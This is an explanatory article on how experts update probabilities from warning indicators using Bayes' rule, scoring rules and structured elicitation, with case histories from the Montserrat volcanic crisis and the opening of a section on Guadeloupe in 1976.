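# Updating expert probabilities from warning indicators: volcanic crises, intelligence warning and AI evaluations

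## How an indicator should change a probability

Experts in several fields give officials a probability that something harmful will happen, then revise it as new signs appear. Volcanologists do this when a volcano shows unrest, such as more frequent earthquakes, and a government must decide whether to evacuate nearby towns. Intelligence analysts do it when a country moves troops towards a neighbour's border. More recently, researchers who assess the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to do it with test results, for instance when a new model completes hacking tasks that earlier models failed. The earthquake rate, the troop movement and the test score are all indicators, meaning observable signs that experts take as evidence about a hidden state, such as rising magma, or about a future harm.

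These experts all have to revise a probability when a warning indicator changes. For example, a panel may have put the chance of an eruption in the next month at 2%, and then the earthquake rate triples overnight. The new chance can be calculated exactly with probability theory if the panel can supply two more numbers, but getting them is most of the practical difficulty.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

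The panel's 2% is its prior, the probability it held just before the new reading. A prior often starts from a base rate, which is how often the event happens in comparable cases. Here, that is the share of months of unrest at similar volcanoes that ended in an eruption. The prior can differ from the base rate because the panel may already have taken earlier indicators into account.

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another is true, and swapping the two can change it. The probability of a high earthquake rate given a coming eruption may be 60%, while the probability of an eruption given a high earthquake rate is far lower. The panel wants the second probability, but the first is easier to estimate from records of past eruptions.

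Bayes' rule connects them, and it is simplest when the probabilities are turned into odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 2% becomes 2/98, or about 0.02. Orloff and Bloom (2022), in *Bayesian Updating*, give the rule in this form:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The posterior is the probability of the hypothesis after the reading. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the reading if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio above 1 raises the estimate, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves it unchanged, however alarming the reading looks. An indicator is diagnostic when its ratio is far from 1.

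Suppose, using invented numbers, that the tripled earthquake rate appears in 60% of the months that end in an eruption and in 10% of those that do not. The ratio is 60/10 = 6. Multiplying 2/98 by 6 gives odds of about 0.122, and dividing those odds by one plus the odds gives a probability of about 11%. The absence of the signal is also evidence. If the panel had looked for it and not found it, the ratio would have been 40/90, or 0.44, and the estimate would have fallen to about 0.9%.

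A sign that is six times as likely before an eruption as otherwise raises a 2% probability to only 11%, a smaller jump than many people expect, because the base rate is low. Orloff and Bloom give the example of a medical test that detects 99% of cases of a disease and wrongly flags 2% of healthy people, so a positive result is about 50 times as likely in someone who has the disease as in someone who doesn't. If 0.5% of the population has the disease, a person who tests positive has only about a 20% chance of being ill.

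Another of their examples, from a textbook by David MacKay, concerns the phrase "consistent with". Two people leave blood at a crime scene, one of type O, which 60% of the local population has, and one of the rare type AB. A suspect, Oliver, has type O. The blood is consistent with his having been there, but the likelihood ratio for his presence is 0.83. It counts slightly against him because two strangers would produce that pair of blood types a little more often than Oliver and one stranger would. Similarly, an analyst who reports that a troop movement is consistent with a planned invasion still needs to estimate how likely the movement would be if no invasion were planned.

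### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a second indicator, such as a rise in volcanic gas, also has a ratio of 6. Multiplying again would make the odds 36 × 2/98 and the probability about 42%, but whether the panel may do so depends on how the two indicators are related.

The ratios for two signs can be multiplied if the signs are conditionally independent. This means that among the months that end in an eruption, seeing one sign does not change the chance of seeing the other, and the same is true among the months that do not. Conditional independence does not guarantee plain independence, or the reverse, so two conditionally independent signs can still tend to occur together. Orloff and Bloom give the example of a die drawn at random from a drawer of dice with different numbers of sides, and rolled twice. A 7 on the first roll rules out the dice with fewer than seven sides and so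 makes an 11 on the second more likely. Once the die is known, though, the first roll does not change the chances for the second, and the ratios multiply correctly. Earthquakes and gas likewise tend to occur together because rising magma causes both, and that correlation does not make it wrong to multiply their ratios. Multiplying becomes a problem when they would still tend to occur together even if we knew whether magma was rising, because they have some other cause in common or because one is a by-product of the other.

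If the second sign only repeats the first, as when two newspaper reports rest on one source, its ratio given the first sign is 1 and the probability stays at 11%. Most real pairs of signs fall between this extreme and full independence. The table covers 10,000 invented months of unrest, 200 of which end in an eruption. In the row for partial overlap, among months with the earthquake signal, the gas signal follows in 80% of those that end in an eruption and 40% of the others, so its ratio is 2.

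| What the panel has seen | Months with an eruption | Months without | Probability of eruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 200 | 9,800 | 2% |
| Earthquake signal | 120 | 980 | 11% |
| Both signals, the second a repeat | 120 | 980 | 11% |
| Both signals, partial overlap | 96 | 392 | 20% |
| Both signals, conditionally independent | 72 | 98 | 42% |

The same two readings could justify any probability from 11% to 42%, and the panel can't tell which is right from the readings alone. It also needs to know how the signs arise, or have enough past cases to count how often they appear together. Multiplying the ratios without either can count the same evidence twice, and the mistake is hard to spot afterwards because each step of the arithmetic is correct.

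### Three ways to get the new number

The organisers can reconvene the panel, show the experts the new reading and ask for a new probability, preferably through structured elicitation, a fixed procedure for obtaining and combining expert judgments. Some procedures, such as Roger Cooke's Classical Model, give more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers. Asking again lets the experts use everything they know, including things nobody thought to list beforehand. But each expert updates privately, so if the panel's probability rises from 2% to 15%, an outsider cannot tell whether the panel judged the indicator to be strong, counted it twice or was swayed by something irrelevant.

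The organisers can instead ask the experts in advance, "If the earthquake rate triples, what will your probability be?" The answer is a conditional probability that anyone can look up when the reading arrives. Because the experts answer before they know the result, they cannot adjust their interpretation of the indicator to suit it. This works only for readings that someone foresaw. The answer also holds only if the experts learn nothing else relevant in the meantime, which almost never happens in a real crisis.

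Some evidence also suggests that people answer the advance question badly. In *Updating*, Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012) compared students who learned a fact with students who only supposed it. In one experiment, participants estimated the chance that Bill Clinton had won (or lost) a given swing state in the 1992 US presidential election. Students who had just seen the real result in another state gave the same outcome an average chance of 64% in the new one. Those told to suppose that result gave 53%, close to the 51% from a control group that heard about no other state. The learners were also more accurate. In two further experiments, with decks of cards, the group averages barely differed, but the learners again came closer to the true proportions. Each group had only 20 Princeton undergraduates, none of them expert in the subject, so the result may not carry over to a volcano observatory.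 It is still a reason to suspect that conditional forecasts collected in advance will understate how much experts change their probabilities when the reading is real.

The remaining way is to build a model that recalculates the probability. The prior and the likelihoods come from experts or historical records, and the model multiplies them. Volcanologists have retrospectively estimated such likelihoods for the signs seen in the 1976 crisis on Guadeloupe. A model applies the same weights every time, and critics can inspect them. It can also include an uncertain reading. If the panel is 70% sure, after examining the instrument, that the earthquake signal is genuine, it can take a weighted average of the two earlier answers, 0.7 × 11% + 0.3 × 0.9%, and get about 8%. Zhao and colleagues identify this rule, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed, as the one suited to uncertain evidence.

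However, if a model's designers left out a dependence between two indicators, the model will double count them every time because it can't use judgment to correct the error.

### Event trees and Bayesian networks

Volcanologists have used two kinds of diagram for such models. An event tree starts from the present situation and branches into successive events, with a probability on each branch. A minimal one has three nodes: the volcano is restless, magma is ascending, and the volcano erupts. If there is a 31% chance that magma is ascending, and a 30% chance that ascending magma erupts within the month, the chance of an eruption along that path is 0.31 × 0.30, or about 9%. Further branches can cover the size of the eruption or the direction of the flows, and each further probability is conditional on all the events before it.

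The tree is easy to read and explain to an official. Its weakness is that someone has to supply a new figure in place of the 31% whenever an instrument changes. Its order is also logically odd, as the University of South Florida's *Bayesian Belief Networks* describes, because the tree runs from unrest to magma, whereas in the ground the magma causes the unrest.

A Bayesian network draws the arrows in the causal direction. It is a diagram of linked variables, each with a table of conditional probabilities, and observing one variable changes the probabilities of the rest. In the University of South Florida example, magma ascent is a hidden variable with two arrows leading out of it, one to the seismic signal and one to eruption. Some invented values show how it works:

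- The prior probability that magma is ascending is 10%.
- The seismic signal is high in 80% of cases when magma is ascending and in 20% when it is not.
- Ascending magma erupts within the month in 30% of cases, and without ascent there is no eruption.

Before any reading, the chance of an eruption is 0.10 × 0.30 = 3%. The probability of both ascent and a high signal is 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08, and the probability of a high signal without ascent is 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18. If the signal is high, the chance of ascent is therefore 0.08/0.26, or 31%, a figure that had to be assumed in the event tree. The chance of an eruption rises to about 9%. If the signal is low, the chance of an eruption drops to 0.8%.

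The seismic signal has a likelihood ratio of 4 for magma ascent but only about 3.3 for eruption, because magma often rises and then stalls. Evidence about a hidden state is weaker evidence about the harm that state may cause, so a panel that applies the ratio of 4 to eruption will overestimate its probability. Adding a second indicator to the network as another arrow from magma ascent assumes that the two indicators are independent, given whether magma is ascending. If they share some other cause, the network needs a variable for that cause.

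### Scoring the forecasts

A single outcome cannot show whether a forecast of 11% was right or wrong. A long series of forecasts can be checked for calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If a panel is well calibrated, the event should follow about one in ten of its 10% forecasts. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, tabulated 85 rain forecasts in this way. When the forecasters had put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained about half the time. Rain was more frequent after higher forecasts, but the forecasters needed to adjust their probabilities to match the observed frequencies.

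The Brier score, which comes from the same paper, is the average squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe rather than exaggerating their confidence.

Brier's own example has ten forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions. On the modern scale of 0 to 1 they score 0.095 (he counted rain and no-rain separately, which doubles the figure to 0.19). A forecaster with no ability to tell one occasion from another could have said 30% every time. That would have scored (3 × 0.7² + 7 × 0.3²)/10 = 0.21. The Brier skill score compares the two:

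skill = 1 − (forecast's score / reference score) = 1 − 0.095/0.21 = 0.55

The skill score is 1 for a perfect forecaster, 0 for one who does no better than the reference, and negative for one who does worse. Comparing forecasters with the reference matters most for rare events, because a forecaster who always says "almost certainly not" will have a very good raw score. The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, an international group of weather-forecasting specialists, warns of this problem. It adds that the skill score is unstable in small samples and needs more cases the rarer the event is.

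A panel that used the invented earthquake signal perfectly would forecast 11% when the signal appeared and 0.9% when it did not. Over the long run, its skill score would be only about 0.05 against a constant forecast of 2%. A few dozen forecasts, with perhaps one eruption among them, would be too few to distinguish that panel from one with no skill.

### The estimate and the decision

Whether a probability of 11% justifies an evacuation depends on how bad the two possible mistakes would be. The mistakes are a missed event, in which the harm arrives and nobody has acted, and a false alarm, in which people act and the harm does not come. Woo (2008), in *Probabilistic criteria for volcano evacuation decisions*, weighs the high expense of a mass evacuation against the potentially much greater harm of lives lost if officials call it late or not at all.

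In *Principles of volcanic risk metrics*, Marzocchi and Woo (2009) turn this into a rule. If protection costs C and an unprotected community would lose L in the event, acting minimises the expected cost whenever the event's probability exceeds C/L. For Vesuvius, they put the economic loss from a three-month evacuation at about 8,000 euros per person and the value of a life saved at 800,000 euros or more, a ratio of about 0.01. They assume that evacuation would save the lives of one in ten evacuees, which gives a threshold of 0.01/0.1, or 10%. If it would save one in five, the threshold halves to 5%. These inputs are rough, and they expect the civil protection authorities to revise many of them.

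Ten per cent is far below the confidence at which a scientist would normally announce a finding. Marzocchi and Woo observe that waiting for more certainty may suit volcanologists, who fear blame for a false alarm, much better than it suits the people living near the volcano. False alarms also do harm, including months of disrupted livelihoods and some loss of trust in the scientists. At Tungurahua in Ecuador in 1999, volcanologists accepted some of this harm when they gave an early alert that led to a temporary evacuation.

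A panel that gives probabilities does better to report its estimate unchanged and let officials lower their threshold for acting when a miss would have very serious consequences. Otherwise the panel and the officials may each add a safety margin without knowing that the other has done so. The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research notes that deliberately overforecasting a rare event may be justified when a miss would be that serious, as with fog at airports, and this is sensible for a yes-or-no warning.

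Near the threshold, small errors in the likelihoods can change the decision. The invented panel's posterior of 11% is just above the Vesuvius threshold. If the earthquake signal had appeared in 12% of the months without an eruption instead of 10%, the likelihood ratio would have been 5 and the posterior about 9%, too low to trigger an evacuation under the rule.

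## Montserrat: the same panel asked again for years

The Soufrière Hills volcano takes up about a third of Montserrat, a small Caribbean island with some 12,000 residents in 1995. Steam explosions began that July, after about 400 years of quiet. The activity grew more violent, and stiff lava piled up in a dome over the vent. When part of a dome collapses, it can set off a pyroclastic flow, a fast avalanche of hot gas and ash that kills almost everyone in its path. The scientists who came to monitor the volcano had different specialisms and disagreed widely about what it would do next, while officials wanted one piece of advice.

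Before the Montserrat eruption, Willy Aspinall and Gordon Woo had proposed that scientists in a volcanic crisis pool their judgments with Roger Cooke's Classical Model, which engineers were already using in risk assessment. Their proposal followed a public quarrel among volcanologists over Guadeloupe in 1976. Aspinall (2006), in *Structured Elicitation of Expert Judgment for Probabilistic Hazard and Risk Assessment*, describes how the Montserrat team adopted the idea within the first weeks and carried out the first formal elicitation in a volcanic emergency. Nearly all of the more than 70 scientists and technical staff who worked on the monitoring over the next decade took part in the elicitations. The assessments continued long after that, and Aspinall and Wadge (2015), in *Risk assessment case history*, believe that no other volcano has a comparable series.

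### How the Classical Model turns answers into weights

Each expert answers every question with three numbers, called the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. The expert believes the true value has a 5% chance of lying below the first number, a 50% chance of lying below the second and a 95% chance of lying below the third. One Montserrat question was what percentage of volcanic deaths worldwide pyroclastic flows had caused. An expert who answered 10, 30 and 60 would be 90% sure that the figure was between 10% and 60%.

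That was a seed question, one whose answer the organisers knew. Another was about the published cost of a well-known evacuation. The organisers wrote a small set of these in a hurry. They wanted to test how well people reason about volcanic hazards under uncertainty, more than how much they had read.

The three quantiles divide the possible values into four intervals. If the expert is well calibrated, the true answers should fall into them in the proportions p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). The organisers count the proportions that actually fell into each interval, s, and measure the gap between the two. Cooke's supplement on the method, *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, gives the formula:

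I(s | p) = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

This gap is zero when the proportions match exactly. If the expert's probabilities are right, 2N × I(s | p) approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, where N is the number of seed questions. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would show a gap at least this large by chance. The table gives the scores of four invented experts who each answered 20 seed questions.

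| Expert | True answers in each interval | Gap, I(s \| p) | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, matches exactly | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B, misses slightly too often | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.044 | 0.62 |
| C, so cautious as never to miss | 0, 10, 10, 0 | 0.105 | 0.24 |
| D, overconfident | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.511 | 0.00014 |

Expert B's 90% ranges missed four of the 20 answers, when about two misses would be expected, and the difference could easily be bad luck. Expert D's ranges missed ten, which is unlikely to be bad luck. Expert C's ranges were too wide, but the penalty for this is fairly small, so the method needs another way to discourage vagueness.

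This is the information score. For each question, the organisers draw a flat background distribution across the whole span of the experts' answers, usually extended by 10% at either end, and measure how much more concentrated the expert's own distribution is:

information score = average over all questions of I(expert's distribution | background)

The true answers play no part in it. Doubling the score corresponds roughly to halving the distance between the 5% and 95% quantiles. The expert's weight is then the product of the two scores, subject to a cut-off, α:

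weight = calibration score × information score, if the calibration score is at least α; otherwise 0

Cooke included the cut-off so that experts maximise their long-run expected score if and only if they state what they really believe. The theory requires a cut-off but does not determine its value, so analysts usually try different values and keep the one whose pooled forecast scores best on the seed questions. An expert given zero weight this way may still have good scores, since a smaller group may already cover what that expert would have added.

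The pooled forecast for each real question is the weighted average of the experts' distributions:

pooled distribution = Σ (weight × expert's distribution) / Σ weights

It averages whole distributions, including their tails, so two confident experts who disagree produce a forecast with two peaks.

An expert's weight depends much more on calibration than on information score. Aspinall notes that with ten experts and 20 seed questions, calibration scores can differ by a factor of more than 10,000, while information scores seldom differ by more than a factor of three. If the invented Expert D gave ranges narrow enough to earn twice Expert B's information score, D would still have about 1/2,200 of B's weight.

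### How unequal the weights should be

Among the 70 or so people scored on Montserrat, the highest weight was 48,000 times the lowest. Part of that ratio comes from the test itself, which penalizes any departure from perfect calibration more heavily when there are more seed questions, just as landing heads 60% of the time is stronger evidence of a biased coin after 1,000 tosses than after ten. The analyst can reduce this effect by lowering the test's power, which means calculating the scores as if there had been fewer seed questions. At half power the Montserrat ratio fell to 174:1, and at a third of full power to 27:1. For the invented experts, cutting the power to a third raises B's calibration score from 0.62 to 0.90 and D's from 0.00014 to 0.08, so the ratio between them drops from about 4,500:1 to about 11:1.

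Aspinall explains that the people who commission an elicitation find a narrower spread of weights easier to accept. They often doubt that the seed questions are a fair test for their particular problem, as they did on Montserrat. The owners of a British study of dam safety had similar worries. In one version they capped the ratio of weights at 100:1, and in another they required at least six of the eleven experts to keep some weight. For most questions, the six-expert version gave much the same results as full optimisation, because the experts who lost their weight had little influence to begin with.

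A drawback of reducing the power is that experts whose ranges often miss the truth regain influence, and the pooled range widens to include their more extreme values. Aspinall sees some merit in the wider range as a conservative picture of the group's uncertainty. But adjusting the power makes an expert's weight depend on a setting the analyst chooses as well as on the expert's answers.

### The event tree of 1995 and 1996

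The Montserrat team first elicited probabilities in August and September 1995, and again on 30 March and 27 August 1996. Aspinall's chapter combines the three rounds in one event tree, which starts from unrest at the volcano. Early branches distinguish unrest without magma from a magmatic eruption, and an eruption that begins with a lava dome from one that begins with an explosion. The last branches concern where pyroclastic flows would go, for example only into the Tar River valley, or to the north or west.

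The last part of the tree is a forecast for six months. The experts gave one of two main courses of events a probability of 0.92 and divided it into three outcomes with conditional probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, so the overall probabilities were 0.09, 0.55 and 0.28. They divided the other course, at 0.08, into three outcomes with conditional probabilities of 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04, or 0.05, 0.03 and 0.003 overall. The experts were therefore nearly sure of the main course of events, but they gave no single outcome a probability above 0.55.

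The unrest turned out to be magmatic. The volcano built a dome that grew in pulses for years and produced both collapses and explosions. As the eruption settled some of the questions from 1995, such as whether magma was involved, the experts gave new probabilities for the rest. They did not have to state a likelihood ratio for an earthquake count or a gas measurement. This made the procedure workable in a crisis, but it left no record of how much each observation had changed a probability.

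The public version also left out the experts' uncertainty. Every branch had a central value and a 90% range, but the team kept the ranges for scientific meetings and risk models because showing them all on the tree would have confused most readers. An official who saw 0.55 beside 0.28 therefore couldn't tell whether the experts considered the difference meaningful.

### From hazard forecasts to risk assessments

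On 25 June 1997 the dome collapsed in three main stages within 20 minutes. A pyroclastic flow killed 19 people inside the exclusion zone. Between 22 September and 22 October the volcano exploded 75 times, on average once every nine and a half hours. A Risk Assessment Panel carried out the first comprehensive assessment that December.

By then the scientists had been eliciting probabilities of volcanic events for more than two years. The December assessment combined those probabilities with information about where people were. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer drew random values from the experts' distributions thousands of times and calculated how many people would die each time. The results gave the probability of at least a given number of deaths, and the yearly chance that the volcano would kill an individual resident of a given zone.

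Sparks and Aspinall (2004), in *Volcanic Activity*, describe one such assessment in detail. In 2002 the dome was growing without pause, and people lived in the lower Belham Valley, northwest of the volcano. The panel had to estimate the chance that a pyroclastic flow would reach them within six months. It concluded from past flows and computer models that a collapse of 3 million cubic metres would very likely reach the lower valley and that one of 10 million would reach the sea. Historical records suggested that 90% of the people in a flow's path would die.

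The experts had to judge the rest. The most useful indicator was the direction in which new lava was pushing out of the dome, since collapses usually went the same way. The panel considered how likely the lava was to change direction and how often a change triggered a large collapse. It also considered whether heavy rain might trigger a collapse (earlier rain-triggered ones had all gone east) and whether the eruption might stop first. The panel estimated that evacuating the valley would reduce the risk of mass casualties by a factor of ten. The authorities evacuated the area after 8 October 2002. On 12 July 2003 a huge collapse to the east removed the threat, and residents returned in August.

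In 2003 a Scientific Advisory Committee appointed by the UK government took over from the panel. It usually met every six months to review the observatory's data, computer models and evidence from similar volcanoes. Because elicitation is tiring, the committee normally considered only 10 to 30 scenarios, such as a large dome collapse or a sideways blast, and mostly estimated their probability over the following year. In one round it estimated a 34% chance, with a range from 6% to 66%, that the next significant development within a year would be a return of flowing lava. The committee kept the same basic method throughout so that officials could compare assessments without changes in the calculations affecting the reported risk.

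Aspinall and Wadge explain that each one-year forecast was valid only until the next significant event, because the experts had given their probabilities on the assumption that current conditions would continue. If part of the dome fell away after two months, the committee had to update its estimates. Reviews were held regularly anyway, and this rule was meant to stop anyone from relying on an outdated number between reviews.

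The Montserrat Volcano Observatory, not the committee, handled daily warnings. It monitored the volcano, advised on immediate dangers and recommended changes in the Hazard Level, the official scale that determined who could enter which zone. The committee relied on the observatory's data but brought in outside experts with more time to analyse longer-term risks. Aspinall and Wadge, who worked on the committee's assessments, think this division of labour worked well.

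The effect of the forecasts is hard to trace. The authorities never formally told the committee why they moved a zone boundary, and few if any of their decisions can be linked to specific advice from it, although most were consistent with the assessed risk. Montserrat had no agreed level of tolerable risk, and officials did not use a cost-benefit threshold like the one proposed for Vesuvius. Several later flows came so close to populated areas that they could easily have injured or killed people if officials had not updated the access restrictions. As of 2014, the volcano had killed nobody since June 1997. The restrictions deserve much of the credit, but it is difficult to say how much the probabilities contributed.

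### Scoring 110 forecasts

Aspinall and Wadge compared 110 of the committee's probabilities with what happened. They classed 75 as life-critical and reported that 83% of those had a positive Brier skill score, meaning they beat an "uninformed" baseline forecast. Aspinall's lecture slides, *Some Case Histories of Expert Elicitation* (2013), list positive scores for 84 of all 110 forecasts and 61 of the 75 life-critical ones. The latter is 81%, although the slides also print 83%. By subtraction, 23 of the 35 less critical forecasts (66%) had positive scores.

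The 14 life-critical forecasts that failed to beat the baseline included some important life-threatening scenarios. Aspinall attributes these failures to caution, presumably because the experts had given fairly high probabilities to dangerous events that did not happen.

This is a better record than most expert panels can offer, since most never check their forecasts at all. How impressive it is depends on the baseline. The slides define the baseline's Brier score as

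baseline score = f × (1 − f)

where f is the overall frequency of the event, for example from climate records. They do not list the frequencies used for Montserrat. A weather service can count rainy days over decades, but a volcano erupting for the first time in centuries offers no such record, so someone has to choose f.

The formula can also overstate the experts' skill if the committee applied it to one forecast at a time, as the count of positive scores suggests. Suppose an event has a frequency of 20%, which makes the baseline score 0.16. The experts give it a 35% chance and it does not happen. Their Brier score is 0.35², or about 0.12, so they appear to have beaten the baseline. But a forecast of 20% would have scored 0.04, which is much better. If most of the life-critical events did not occur, the experts could have received many positive scores just by calling them fairly unlikely.

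Counting positive scores also ignores their size, so a badly wrong forecast counts the same as a near miss. The 110 forecasts are not independent tests, because many were made six months apart about the same volcano in much the same state. Forecasts that lapsed early are awkward to score, and Aspinall's slides list how to write forecast questions that "can't drop dead" as an unsolved problem.

Finally, the committee was in effect evaluating its own forecasts. Aspinall and Wadge call the forecasters "our experts", and they or their colleagues chose the scenarios and the baseline. The scores may still be right, and outsiders could repeat the exercise with a different baseline because the committee's full reports are public. But the published figures can't show whether the elicitation did better than an ordinary committee discussion would have, or whether weighting the experts improved on a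 simple average.

### A network for a volcano that had gone quiet

After the dome stopped growing in February 2010, officials increasingly wanted to know whether the eruption was over. The committee had set three conditions for declaring it over, which all had to hold at the same time for at least a year: no low-frequency earthquakes of the kind linked to active magma, almost no sulphur dioxide, and no ground movement that suggested pressure building at depth. These were strict yes-or-no tests, but a Bayesian network could treat the same observations as evidence of varying strength.

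Aspinall showed one such network in his 2013 lecture. With no observations entered, it gave a 22.8% probability that the eruption would restart. Entering continued gas output and deep inflation of the ground raised this to 42.1%, and adding low-frequency earthquakes raised it to 63.0%. The earthquakes therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 2.3 for a restart. They also raised the probability of the hidden variable, that magma was ascending, from 56.1% to 84.0%, a ratio of about 4.1. As in the invented network described earlier, the indicator was weaker evidence about the eruption than about the magma.

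In October 2013, ten experts from the observatory and the committee supplied the probabilities for a new network. Sheldrake, Aspinall and colleagues (2017) used it in *Understanding causality and uncertainty in volcanic observations* to forecast when the volcano would next erupt, assuming that it eventually would.

The prior came from the volcano's long-term behaviour. The experts judged whether it was still in a "persistent" regime, in which a volcano erupts for about as long as it rests, or had entered an "episodic" one, in which the rests are far longer than the eruptions. Current gas, earthquake and ground-movement data then updated the prior through another hidden variable, whether conditions in the shallow magma system were making an eruption more likely.

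| Next eruption | Before monitoring data | After monitoring data |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1 year | 38% | 32% |
| In 1 to 5 years | 38% | 35% |
| In 5 to 30 years | 15% | 20% |
| After 30 years or more | 9% | 13% |

The monitoring data changed the forecast very little. The fall from 38% to 32% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 0.77. The standard deviations of the estimates, between 9 and 17 percentage points, were larger than any of the shifts. When the experts combined the three kinds of data, they could conclude little except that the shallow system was about as likely as not to be moving towards an eruption.

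The experts agreed fairly well on what the volcano's current state meant. Nearly all of them associated a rising potential for eruption with an earlier eruption date, and they gave similar forecasts for a volcano in a persistent regime. Their forecasts for an episodic regime varied widely. When asked how likely the observed quiet period and gas output would be in an episodic regime, nine of the ten gave wide ranges centred on 50%, in effect saying that they did not know. The pooled judgment was still that a persistent regime was more than twice as likely as an episodic one.

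After discussing the first results with the experts, the organisers asked some questions again. They had originally asked only how likely each trend in activity was in a persistent regime, and had inferred the likelihoods for the other regime. The second time, they asked about both. The experts' views moved closer together on what a diminishing trend would mean, but remained scattered on a steady or escalating one. Some of the initial disagreement had therefore come from how the questions were asked, and the rest seems to have been real.

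The remaining disagreement probably arises partly because experts give different weight to evidence from other volcanoes. In an anonymous questionnaire, five of twelve respondents rated evidence from Montserrat as clearly more important than evidence from elsewhere, and another five considered the two almost equally useful. Observatory staff tended towards the first view and academics towards the second. Sparks and Aspinall had already tried using other volcanoes as a base rate, by fitting a statistical curve to the durations of 137 dome-building eruptions. They estimated that the Montserrat eruption, after 94 months, had a 3% chance of ending within the next six months. But only 15 of the 137 eruptions had lasted more than five years, so the comparison rested on few cases.

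The elicitation also revealed a problem with treating the indicators as independent. Experts who thought the gas data pointed to an eruption tended to think the same of the earthquakes and the ground movement. They may have formed an overall view of the volcano first and let it influence how they read each instrument. The network took a weighted average of the three readings instead of multiplying their likelihood ratios, so this overlap could not inflate the forecast through double counting. The drawback is that three signs pointing the same way count for no more than one, even when they are independent.

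At the same meeting, the organisers asked directly for the chance that nothing significant would happen in the next 12 months. The pooled answer was 67%, and the network's figure for no eruption was 68%. Sheldrake and colleagues find the match promising but acknowledge that it raises the question of whether the network was worth the effort. They answer that the network shows where the uncertainty comes from, which a single overall number cannot do. The same people supplied both figures, so the match does not show that either was accurate. The volcano had not erupted again by September 2016, so both figures had favoured the correct outcome for those 12 months.

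### Do performance weights help?

Cooke's supplement gives good evidence that experts differ enough for weighting to matter. Across 49 studies from 2006 to 2019, only 140 of 530 experts had calibration scores above 5%, the usual threshold in a statistical test. Most studies had one or two experts above that threshold, and the best and worst scores in a study generally differed by a factor of at least 10,000. A simple average gives a poorly calibrated expert as much influence as a well-calibrated one.

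The choice of weights can change the answer a great deal. Aspinall's slides describe a study of deaths in Kuwait connected with the first Gulf War, in which six experts' best estimates ranged from 13 to 2,874. Weighting the experts equally gave 82 deaths, with a 90% range from 18 to 400. Weighting them by performance gave 35, with a range from 16 to 54. The United Nations commission considering Kuwait's compensation claim rejected expert judgment as evidence altogether because it was not "actual data".

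A narrower range is useful only if the truth still falls inside it often enough. *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination* compares the two ways of pooling and finds that roughly as many performance-weighted forecasts as equal-weighted ones fall below the 5% threshold for calibration. The performance-weighted forecasts tend to score somewhat higher on calibration, and their lead grows when the score also includes information. However, the comparison uses the same seed questions that set the weights, which favours performance weighting. Cross-validation is fairer because it sets the weights on some of the seed questions and scores both kinds of forecast on the others, so an expert's luck on the first group doesn't inflate the score.

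Cross-validation only tests whether skill carries over from some seed questions to others. On Montserrat, skill at answering questions about past eruptions also had to carry over to forecasting one volcano. Aspinall accepts that this assumption is harder to defend in volcanology than in weather forecasting, where forecasters can be scored on the same thing they predict. He also cites a review which found that simple methods of combining experts' judgements do at least as well as more elaborate ones. He takes this finding as support for the Classical Model, because its last step is a plain weighted average, but a critic could as easily cite it in favour of equal weights.

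Seed questions can also miss contradictions between an expert's judgements, so someone who contradicts themselves could still earn an excellent calibration score. Donovan, Eiser and Sparks (2017), in *Expert opinion and probabilistic volcanic risk assessment*, surveyed scientists at volcano observatories about the chance of a major eruption at their own volcano. They asked for the chance within 3, 30 and 300 years, and also for the number of years within which an eruption was at least as likely as not. Of 70 respondents, 71% gave inconsistent answers. For instance, someone might give a 10% chance of an eruption within 30 years but an even chance within 20. The scientists were filling in a survey with no crisis under way, so a trained panel with a facilitator might do better.

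Montserrat's experts had years to get used to the method, but only nine of the 28 experts in an April 2021 exercise had done an elicitation before. The exercise, described in *Structured elicitation of expert judgement in real-time eruption scenarios* (Tadini, Harris and colleagues, 2022), used an invented crisis at Piton de la Fournaise, a volcano on the French island of La Réunion, in which lava broke out in an inhabited area. The experts joined by video call from nine countries. They received four bulletins, 20 minutes apart, and answered three questions about each.

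Full optimisation would have given all the weight to two of the 28 experts. The organisers lowered the cut-off to a calibration score of 1%, which kept eight. They had also dropped one of the 16 seed questions after seeing how widely its answers varied, which they describe as normal practice. Both decisions are reasonable, but they show again how much the organisers can change the weights after the experts have answered.

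The first bulletin reported earthquakes and ground movement, and participants estimated the chance of an eruption within six hours. The scientists' weighted answers peaked near 90%, while those of the small group made up mainly of civil protection officers peaked near 20%. The pooled answers had a median of 41% and ranged from 6% to 90%. An official who saw only the median would have mistaken a sharp disagreement for moderate concern. Tadini and colleagues recommend asking experts the seed questions once or twice a year while a volcano is quiet, so that the weights are ready before a crisis.

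## Guadeloupe 1976: what each sign was worth

The volcanologists on Montserrat restated their probabilities for years without recording how much each observation had changed them. In 2007 a group that included some of the same people studied an older crisis, on the nearby French island of Guadeloupe. They estimated how likely each warning sign would have been if magma was moving underground, and how likely if it was not. From these estimates we can calculate how much each sign should have shifted the odds that magma was moving, including one sign that turned out to be a mistake.

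### The crisis

La Soufrière, the volcano on Guadeloupe, had its last confirmed major magmatic eruption around 1530. In a magmatic eruption, fresh magma reaches the surface. Every eruption since 1690 had been phreatic, meaning heated groundwater burst out as steam and threw up old rock. A phreatic explosion is dangerous near the vent, but a magmatic eruption can send pyroclastic flows into towns, so officials in 1976 needed to know which to expect.

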